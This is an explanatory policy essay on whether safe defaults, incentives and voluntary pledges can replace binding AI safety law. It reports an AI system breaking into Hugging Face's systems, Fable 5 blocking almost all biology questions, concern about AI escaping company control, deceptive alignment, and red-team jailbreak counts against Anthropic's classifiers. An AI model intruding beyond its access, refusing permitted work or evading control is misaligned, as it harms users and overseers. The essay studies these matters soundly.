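# Can making safe choices the default replace binding AI safety rules?

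## Defaults, compliance costs and binding rules in AI today

Companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) make many decisions that affect its safety, such as which tests to run before a release, which requests a system will refuse, and whether outsiders may check the results. A government can order a company to take the safer option. It can also leave the choice to the company and try to make the safer option the default, or inexpensive enough that the company has little reason to avoid it. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the second approach can replace the first. The disagreement is mostly about how companies behave, though some of it arises because people use "default" to mean several different things.

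### The default and its chooser

A default is the option that takes effect unless someone acts to change it. For example, a cloud company might rent out a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) with a content filter that is already on when a customer opens an account. The filter blocks requests such as those for help with making a nerve agent. To turn it off, the customer has to find the setting, fill in a form giving a reason and perhaps wait a week for an answer. The opt-out cost of a default is the effort, money, delay and embarrassment involved in leaving it.

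Setting a default is one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that forbids nothing and barely changes incentives. If a customer needed six months and a lawyer to turn the filter off, the default would be more like a fee than a nudge, and research on nudges would be a poor guide to what the customer would do.

An organisational default is one that a firm, agency or other body, rather than a consumer or an employee, decides whether to keep. Suppose a bank builds an assistant on the rented model. A consumer who chats with the assistant may find a switch for the filter in the settings. An employee uses an internal version, for which the IT department has already picked the setting. The bank decides whether the filter stays on in the versions it offers to consumers and employees.

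Only the organisation's choice bears on whether defaults can replace binding rules. AI safety laws put duties on companies, so a default can stand in for such a law only if companies keep it. A bank clerk who leaves the filter on through inertia does some good, but only because the bank had already preset it. Studies of clerks don't show what the bank would do if the filter were losing it customers. A bank may be more likely than a clerk to change a default, because it employs people to find settings that cost money, and one afternoon spent on a form pays off across every customer it has. But committees and habits may make a bank slower to change, and the manager who switches off a safety feature may later have to answer for it.

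Someone also has to be able to set the default. For the bank, the cloud company does it. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, often has nobody upstream who could preset the model's behaviour. Its own management can set a default, such as a release procedure that stops a launch after a failed safety test unless an executive signs a waiver, but management can also rewrite that procedure at any time. Gatekeepers may have more influence. These are private bodies, such as browser makers, cloud providers or insurers, that can refuse service to those who ignore their conditions. Such a refusal changes a company's incentives so much that it is hardly a nudge, even though it isn't backed by law.

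### Presetting the safe option and making it cheaper

"Making safety the easy choice" can mean presetting the safe option, so that it applies when a company does nothing. It can also mean reducing the money or effort the safe option requires. For example, a government or non-profit might offer free testing tools, a standard template for safety reports, or subsidies for audits.

Such help reduces compliance cost, which is the money, staff time and delay involved in following a safety practice. Compliance cost overlaps with the safety tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by choosing the safer way to build or release an AI system. The fee for a safety test is a compliance cost. If a model gives worse answers because its developer trained it more cautiously, that loss is part of the safety tax, and templates will not reduce it.

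An example with invented numbers shows how defaults and compliance costs affect behavior separately. Suppose the bank's filter also blocks harmless requests, which loses the bank $40,000 of business a year, while the form for turning it off takes $2,000 of staff time. A bank that compares these costs turns the filter off, even if it was preset. If engineers improve the filter until it loses the bank only $1,000 a year, the same bank keeps it for the year because the form now costs more than the filter. A bank that never compares the costs keeps the preset filter in both cases, but it might leave an excellent free filter unused for years if it had to install it.

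Competitive pressure is the loss a company expects if it keeps a safety practice while its rivals do not. Here it would increase the $40,000, because customers annoyed by a refusal could move to a bank whose assistant refuses less. The preset does not reduce this pressure, but a cheaper and more accurate filter does, to the extent that it gives customers less to be annoyed about.

A voluntary commitment works differently from a safe default or lower compliance costs. It is a public promise that a company can change or break without legal penalty for the breach itself. Dropping a promised practice may be embarrassing, but the promise doesn't preset the safe option or make it cheaper. Companies often have to act to keep their promises, such as by hiring a team or signing a contract with an auditor. In those cases, a company that does nothing breaks its promise, so inertia works against safety.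 Evidence that people stick with defaults therefore doesn't directly show that companies will keep their promises, though defaults and voluntary commitments are often presented together as the "light-touch" alternative to law.

A binding rule is a legal duty with an enforcer and a penalty for breach. In the bank example, a $500,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of being caught adds $50,000 to the expected cost of switching the filter off, which is enough to keep it on. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the rule adds only $5,000, and a bank that considered only money would break it. Real companies also obey laws out of habit, for their reputation, or because their lawyers insist. Unlike one company's promise, a rule also binds rivals within its reach, which reduces competitive pressure.

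### What is voluntary in December 2026

The most prominent American scheme is a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which also goes by the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

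1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they turn up.
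3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The document includes no penalty. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

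The four layers had no deadlines in September, but gained some in early December, after the companies met the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by that date, which is a weaker commitment than the others. (SpaceX replaces xAI, which it owns, in the December list.) The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

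LaCasse called these deadlines "binding" in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but also reported that the repercussions, if any, for missing one are unknown. Without a penalty, a deadline is still part of a voluntary commitment, but it makes failure easier to see because the test is whether a company has an auditor by 31 December.

The ten Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are looser still. They grew out of a September meeting that King Charles III convened at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that runs policy conferences, led the later discussions. LaCasse highlighted the promise that developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", with humans always in control, alongside appeals to prudence, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse also wrote of companies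 signing the principles and found it unclear whether they were binding. The foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), does not mention signatures. It lists people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants, and gives the aim as "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values against which people might judge their choices. The principles are not binding rules because they have no enforcer and no penalty, and it would be hard even to say what counts as a breach of most of them.

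Government access to new models before release is voluntary as well. A June 2026 executive order lets companies show their most cyber-capable systems to national security agencies early, but gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

The companies face no penalty for breaking the Joint Commitment itself, but the conduct involved may still be illegal on other grounds. Duball described a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its AI system broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a Californian computer fraud statute and argue that the AI system's autonomy is no defence.

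### What is binding in December 2026

The main binding rules written for frontier developers in the United States and Europe are the European Union's AI Act and three US state laws, two of which don't take effect until 2027.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that fails to follow its own published framework violates the law, so the framework is binding even though the developer decides most of what it contains.

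New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never learn of them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York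 Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November to enforce the law.

Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and has much the same structure, but it adds one major requirement, independent audits, which California and New York leave optional. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo such audits every year, beginning in 2028. External audit is also the third layer of the Joint Commitment in Washington, but there it is a promise rather than a legal duty.

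The EU AI Act of 2024 goes further. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which works much like a safe harbour (legal protection for organisations that follow a specified practice). Since August 2026, under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $300 million, a hundred times New York's fine for a repeat violation.

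These laws are binding, but that doesn't mean they demand much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, European and industry frameworks up to June 2026 and finds the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary. The American bills that would have required much more failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that duty. Legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law. CSIS concluded that the remaining requirements mirror what the industry was already doing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also impose duties only on developers, so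 a bank that turns off the filter on a rented model violates neither law.

### The federal position

Congress has passed no law of this kind, and Trump continues to oppose one. Duball described the Joint Commitment as a stopgap in the absence of such a law. The president's task force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That deadline falls in mid-February 2027. The task force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

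The administration has been willing to impose binding restrictions on AI. According to CSIS, an export control directive of 12 June 2026 blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The administration has also opposed state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal law that would override them. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force so far, and it is uncertain how long any of them will last. Democrats will lead the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have submitted proposals for what it should pass.

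The Joint Commitment could affect that debate in opposite ways. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start", and a promise may be easier to write into law once companies have learned to keep it. But adopting this weaker measure could also reduce support for a stronger one, an effect called crowding out, if legislators decide that the problem is under control.

Some people would rely on safe defaults and low compliance costs, leaving companies free to depart from the defaults. Others think only binding rules will keep companies to the safe option once it costs them something. A third group wants binding rules that themselves make the safe option easy, for example through safe harbours. These groups disagree about whether the evidence for defaults replicates, whether organisations stay with defaults as individuals are thought to, how much a company must stand to gain before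 it abandons one, and how well voluntary schemes have worked when competition grew.

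## The case for relying on defaults and cheap compliance

The people who make this case range from libertarians who want no new AI law to legal scholars who would support one if they thought it could pass. The writer Adam Thierer is near the libertarian end. He favours what *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes as "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws, encourages voluntary standards and otherwise doesn't intervene. The case rests on four arguments, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

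1. Congress is unlikely to pass costly safety mandates soon. Governments can make safe practices cheaper, or reward them, without such mandates. A modest measure that takes effect does more good than a strong one that fails. So the effort should go into making safety cheap and rewarding.
2. A legislator who writes a mandate has to specify what companies must do. Nobody yet knows which practices make advanced AI safe, and a mistaken law is hard to undo. So companies should stay free to experiment.
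3. Companies under competitive pressure adopt safety practices that cost them little and drop those that cost a lot. Engineers can often make an expensive practice cheap. So cutting the cost will put more safety into use than demanding that companies bear it.
4. Much of the conduct that makes an AI system safe happens where no inspector can see it, and depends on habits inside the company. Rewards and cooperation build such habits better than the threat of punishment does. So policy should rely on rewards.

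These arguments do not depend on companies keeping presets out of inertia. Whether companies do this is disputed, but if they do, a cheap safe option gains a further advantage from being the preset.

### Laws that can't pass or can't yet be written

In *Catalytic Regulation*, published in April, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) made a political case for incentives. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had treated AI policy almost entirely as a race with China, and industry lobbyists had successfully portrayed even light rules as European-style burdens. A senator can back a tax credit for safety research without arguing for restricting American companies. In an essay published the same day, Winter and Bullock argued similarly that an international treaty against building frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even people who want one should support cheaper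 measures in the meantime.

Events since April have weakened the premise. The June export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone, because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. In its announcement of the return, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Three states have also passed safety laws. A costly federal mandate may still be unlikely, but binding rules are not out of reach. Tax credits need an act of Congress too. The case for cheap measures also depends on nothing stronger being available, so it is no reason to turn down a stronger law if the next Congress offers one.

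The argument that nobody knows what to mandate would still apply under a different Congress. Arbel cites studies in which scores on safety benchmarks largely rise with a model's general capability. A law that required a minimum score might then reward companies for building more powerful models. Winter and Bullock add that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock also think that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented.

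Winter and Bullock still think some government oversight of AI is inevitable, because they expect advanced systems to have military uses, perhaps as significant as those of nuclear fission. They would delay detailed mandates because too little is known to write them well. But recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so they want governments to spend almost without limit on that capacity now in order to regulate competently later.

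Ignorance is a problem for incentives too, because an official who certifies AI systems for a tax credit has to define "safe", just as a legislator does. But a badly designed credit would do less harm than a badly designed law, because companies can ignore the credit.

### Conduct that inspectors cannot see

Arbel calls the habits in the fourth argument organisational culture, or what people do "when no one is looking". Culture determines whether a chef washes their hands and whether a nurse reports an accident in surgery. Staff at AI laboratories make many such choices, and officials in Washington know little about them. For example, someone has to decide whether an odd test result deserves another day's work, and an inspector who later reads the safety report will see only the results the team chose to follow up.

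The best evidence that such habits matter comes from what sociologists call high reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, which run dangerous systems with few accidents. Arbel argues that their safety culture can come before regulation, and cites the body that the nuclear industry set up to police itself after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But nuclear plants and air traffic control are among the most closely regulated workplaces in the United States, so they are weak evidence that habits can work without law. It's also unclear how a government would create these habits. Arbel responds that every American lab has an internal "safety faction", and that outside rewards would strengthen it.

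### Catalytic regulation

Arbel calls these rewards catalytic regulation, and proposes four mechanisms.

Tax credits would go to companies that spend money on AI safety research. The large laboratories already have plenty of money, but a credit could affect where a research director assigns engineers and chips. Arbel's example of safety teams getting too few resources is OpenAI, which publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, by Arbel's account, gave it 1% to 2%. The main difficulty is telling safety research from work that simply makes models more capable. Arbel proposes audits, and doubts that companies would build elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But they might not need elaborate schemes. A company could relabel research it was going to do anyway, and the credit would then fund no additional safety work.

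Buyers of certified AI systems would get their own credit, for example 10% of what they spend. Suppose the bank from the earlier example pays $500,000 a year for its model, and the certificate requires the filter to stay on. The bank would get a $50,000 credit, more than the $40,000 of business it loses because of the filter. A buyers' credit could also influence foreign developers who sell to Americans, much as Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned products to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits. The certificate would cover properties such as resistance to hostile inputs and to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Arbel concedes that a full set of criteria may not exist yet, and would start with common-sense criteria and revise them once or twice a year.

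A third set of benefits involves government purchasing and patents. Under an "AI Safety Charter", companies with a strong safety record would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data. A laboratory that publishes a safety technique bears the cost of inventing it, while its rivals can copy it for free. To address this, Arbel would let the inventor patent the technique and charge a modest royalty, but require it to license the technique to everyone on fair terms. This would reward invention but slightly raise compliance costs for everyone else.

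Finally, Arbel would reward safety work with prestige. The president would give a safety medal to perhaps three organisations a year, on condition that they publish some of their safety practices or tools, and a public leaderboard would show who solved recognised safety problems first. Arbel modelled the medal on the Baldrige Award for quality management, which carries no cash prize. An analysis put that award's benefits at about 820 times its costs, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, commissioned the analysis.

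All of these mechanisms change what a company stands to gain, so they are more than nudges. Arbel does not offer them as a replacement for law. Practices that companies develop to earn the rewards could become the standard of "reasonable care" that courts apply in negligence cases, and regulators could build on them later. Arbel's other work includes coercive measures. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposed penalties for non-compliance, and *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. In another essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, Arbel argued for giving the government a "pause button" for AI.

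### Seat belts, orphan drugs and safety flags

Arbel's leading example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in its cars in 1959 and let competitors use the design, although the industry believed that safety didn't sell. Ford had offered belts for $9 three years earlier and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Volvo later became one of the best-known car brands in the world.

Volvo's story shows that a company can put safety first without a mandate and prosper. It isn't evidence for catalytic regulation, because no government paid Volvo or gave it a prize. It also doesn't show that rivals follow. The design was free to copy the whole time, but by Arbel's dates, federal law required seat belts in new cars nine years later, and wearing a three-point belt took decades to become the norm.

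The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 is a closer match, since it gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases that they had neglected. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Arbel doesn't estimate how many would have appeared anyway, and the Act also grants the maker of an approved orphan drug seven years of exclusive sales, so the approvals can't all be attributed to the tax credit. Regulators also have to approve a drug before a company can sell it, while AI safety research has no comparable test of success.

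The example with the most data is the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) run by the federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Worksites with exemplary safety systems may fly a VPP flag and appear on OSHA's website. Arbel reports that their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs* gives a similar figure of 53% below average for 1,232 member sites in 2021.

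Sites need a below-average injury rate to join the VPP. The economist David Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, told Congress that low rates among members were therefore "not convincing evidence" that the programme works. Even a fall in a site's injuries before it joins proves little. Levine asked the committee to imagine that 100 firms with average injury rates all adopt the VPP method, and that the method does nothing. Two years later, by luck alone, some firms would have fewer injuries than before and some would have more. Only those with fewer would qualify, so the members would all be firms that had adopted the method and gone from average to better than average.

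OSHA could have tested this by comparing members with similar sites outside the programme, but *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that it never had. The reported rates were also unreliable. At 35% of the sampled sites with usable data, they differed from the rates OSHA's reviewers noted on their visits. One site reported zero when the true rate was 1.7 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to press workers not to report injuries. For 12% of members, the three-year average rate was above their industry's, and the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2014) found that OSHA's policy let such sites stay in the programme for up to six years.

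Selection probably doesn't explain all of VPP's 50% gap. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied a comparable voluntary certificate, OHSAS 18001, and found that it attracted workplaces already safer than their peers. They then compared changes in injuries at certified workplaces with changes at similar uncertified ones, and estimated that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%. If VPP works about as well, most of its gap comes from which sites join.

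Even that smaller effect occurs under binding law, because VPP members remain subject to OSHA's standards and inspectors still visit after a death or a complaint. Members are also exempt from routine inspections, which is a more tangible reward than a flag. The programme is therefore evidence for adding a voluntary scheme to binding rules, but it provides little evidence about workplaces without such rules.

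### Ten people in a hurried company

Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) bluntly states the argument for making compliance easy. Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, imagines an AI company in a great rush whose leaders give lip service to safety. Ten employees are seriously worried that the company's AI systems could escape its control or cause a catastrophe. They are free to try things, but they have little political capital, and it must always be easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them.

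Shlegeris argues that in that position, the ten can introduce only measures that take few resources and are easy to comply with. They might have 3% of the company's computing power, and the company will roll back any measure that makes a colleague's work harder. They should therefore prefer techniques whose complexity stays inside their own team, even if those are hard to build.

Readers disagreed about how many useful measures this leaves. One, drawing on experience at Google, replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder, because every change to a large production system gets in somebody's way. The same reader later made a partial exception for monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact. They guessed that the team would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power, though that could still support useful work.

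Shlegeris offers a scenario, with no data on which measures real companies have adopted or dropped. The scenario makes it plausible that expensive measures fail in a company like this one. It doesn't show that cheap measures would be enough, and Shlegeris claims only that ten such people are much better than none. The scenario also has no outside authority that could require a measure the company dislikes.

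### A safety tax that fell

If cost decides what companies adopt, it matters how far engineers can reduce it. Anthropic has published unusually clear figures for its "constitutional classifiers", smaller AI systems that watch conversations with a model and block those that seek help with, for example, chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that the first practical version added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, and that the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests. They judged the system viable to deploy. A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the added computing and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

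Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation their safeguard needs in stages. The old system had one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. They first replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads each answer alongside the request that prompted it. This made the safeguard harder to trick but required 50% more computation. They then put a small classifier in front of a large one, so that the large one examined only about 10% of conversations. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier.

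| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's advertised 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Against the old pair, the saving is nearly 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a remaining overhead of roughly 1% of the cost of running a model. The company also advertises a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but most of that fall came before the new design, since the old pair's refusal rate was only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues measured it again. The saving did not come from weakening the safeguard. People paid by Anthropic to attack the final system found one serious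 hole in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair.

This is good evidence that a safety tax can fall quickly, but weaker evidence that low costs lead companies to adopt safeguards, because Anthropic developed its first classifiers while they were still expensive, to meet a voluntary commitment, its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also uses a cheap filter to decide which conversations need a more expensive check, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

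The tax includes lost usefulness as well as computing power. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had reduced these diversions by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. In cybersecurity, the safeguards became more disruptive. To get the June export controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Engineers can make a given safeguard less disruptive, but a more capable model may need a stricter one.

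### When customers pay for unsafe models

A developer needs a reason to pay even a small safety tax, and customers may provide one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, but agencies will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

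The provider moves first and chooses how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains over fees with each agency separately. Each agency can add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. An agency's cost per unit of business is

c = a + b/N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, N is the effective amount of safety training data, b is the accident cost per unit when N is 1, and β sets how fast accidents decline as data grow. If β were 0.5, four times as much data would halve the cost of accidents, and halving it again would take sixteen times the original amount.

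More competing customers can lead the provider to spend more on training, because one round serves them all. In a made-up example, a round costs the provider $200,000 and saves each agency $100,000, and the provider recovers half of each saving through higher fees. Three agencies would bring in $150,000, too little to cover the training, but five would bring in $250,000, so the provider would go ahead. In Tsoy's model, each agency saves less as rivals take some of its business, but adding agencies still never reduces the provider's spending.

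The three-agency case also shows why Tsoy concludes that the provider "may underinvest". The training would have saved the agencies $300,000 in total, well above its cost. They would have paid for it together, but each bargains alone. A subsidy to the provider could correct the underinvestment, which is a point in favour of Arbel's research credit. A legal minimum could also correct it, since in the model minimum safety standards never reduce total safety investment and can increase it, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. Fiercer competition among the agencies doesn't always help. As their services become more alike, their profits shrink, and a provider that charges by the amount of text processed spends less on safety.

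Tsoy assumes that the agencies are identical and that more safety training never makes a model less useful. The second assumption leaves out problems such as Fable 5's blocking of biology questions. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks, the main concern of the new state laws. An agency that loses customers over bad advice can demand a safer chatbot, but people killed by a terrorist with an AI system's help may never have bought anything from its developer. The model also has only one provider, so it doesn't cover a race between developers. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled such a race and found that it may lead firms to put speed ahead of safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

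## The case for binding rules

Companies can decline cheap safeguards and tax credits. Supporters of binding rules think this leaves them too much freedom, because one careless company could cause a disaster even if all the others behaved well. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has argued at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, for government oversight. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stressed the need to ensure that AI laboratories make decisions in the public interest. A week after the Joint Commitment was signed, Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the commitment lets the companies decide how much oversight they get and what it covers.

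Some support for binding rules comes from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Harm to people outside the company

Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on an extra test before it releases a model. The test would catch a flaw that has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping someone carry out an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. On average, the test prevents $100 million of harm, twenty times its cost. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If this one is worth $20 billion, the risk of losing everything in court adds only $2 million to its expected costs, so skipping the test is more profitable. The developer may understand the risk and still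 skip the test, because other people would bear nearly all of the damage.

The argument is weaker for a very large company. In this invented example, a developer worth $500 billion would have $50 million at stake, so it would pay for the test if it expected a court to trace the attack back to its model. It would still turn down a $60 million test whose benefit to society exceeded its cost.

Making compliance cheaper helps here, since even the smaller developer would run the test if engineers got its cost below $2 million, but it doesn't help with tests that stay expensive. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* called for enforceable standards that apply uniformly, warning that otherwise some companies would cut corners for profit and leave society with the costs. Senator Brian Schatz, quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*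 (2026), similarly asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

On its own, this is an argument for making companies pay for the harm they cause, which a liability law could do without requiring specific tests. But liability works poorly when the damage could exceed the company's value, as in the example. A legal duty to run the test applies before anyone gets hurt and doesn't depend on how much the company could later pay.

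### When only cautious companies adopt safety practices

Optional safety practices could also do harm by slowing down the wrong companies. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay whose title uses the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, builds this argument on four premises:

1. Laboratories with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own models to help with research.
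2. Cautious laboratories improve their models more slowly than reckless ones, because testing takes time and computing power.
3. Reckless laboratories are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong push for regulation, cautious laboratories adopt more of the new safety practices that researchers invent than reckless ones do.

Under these premises, each new optional practice widens the gap in speed between cautious and reckless laboratories. In an invented example, a reckless laboratory improves its models by 10% a month and a cautious one by 9.5%. After a year the reckless one is about 6% ahead, a lead that one good idea might reverse. If researchers then persuade the cautious laboratory to adopt further tests that cut its rate to 8%, the gap after a year is about 25%. Under the first premise the gap grows further, because the leader's advantage brings in more money and better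 research tools. The essay concludes that safety research combined with weak policy could leave a more reckless company in front than weak research would have. If the same tests were enforced, they would slow every company.

The essay calls the second premise perhaps its weakest, and there is some evidence against it. Safeguards that add as little overhead as Anthropic's latest classifiers can't slow a company down much. Anthropic also hasn't fallen behind. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described it as the company winning the AI race, even though it promotes itself as the careful one.

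Amodei (2026) thinks caution can even be an advantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff. Amodei asked recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few had done so, Amodei reports, those companies "almost without fail" became more interested in the practice. This is an interested party's recollection, and Amodei doesn't say how many practices spread this way. According to the essay on safety research, business customers might also prefer safer suppliers, but they probably don't care about the same dangers. A company that buys an AI system worries more about leaks of its data than about bioterrorism.

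The uneven-adoption argument probably fails for safeguards that take almost no money or effort, but it is much stronger for delays. Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and nothing requires its rivals to wait too.

### A rule that binds every rival

A company may want every company to delay its launch for safety tests, yet refuse to delay alone. Suppose two developers are each about to launch a model and could each spend another month on safety tests. Finishing the tests is worth $10 million to each developer in avoided lawsuits and embarrassment, but if only one waits, it loses $20 million of business to the other. Each would rather both wait than both launch, because it would gain $10 million and lose no customers. Yet each does better by launching at once, whatever the other does. If the rival waits, launching brings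 in $20 million and waiting only $10 million. If the rival launches, waiting means a net loss of $10 million, while launching means no loss.

A mutual promise solves the problem only if a company would lose more than $10 million by breaking it, for example through damage to its reputation. A reliably enforced legal penalty of that size would also deter companies that don't care about their reputation. This is why a company might sincerely ask for a law that restricts it. In Amodei's words, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, even if Anthropic and most of its rivals operate safely.

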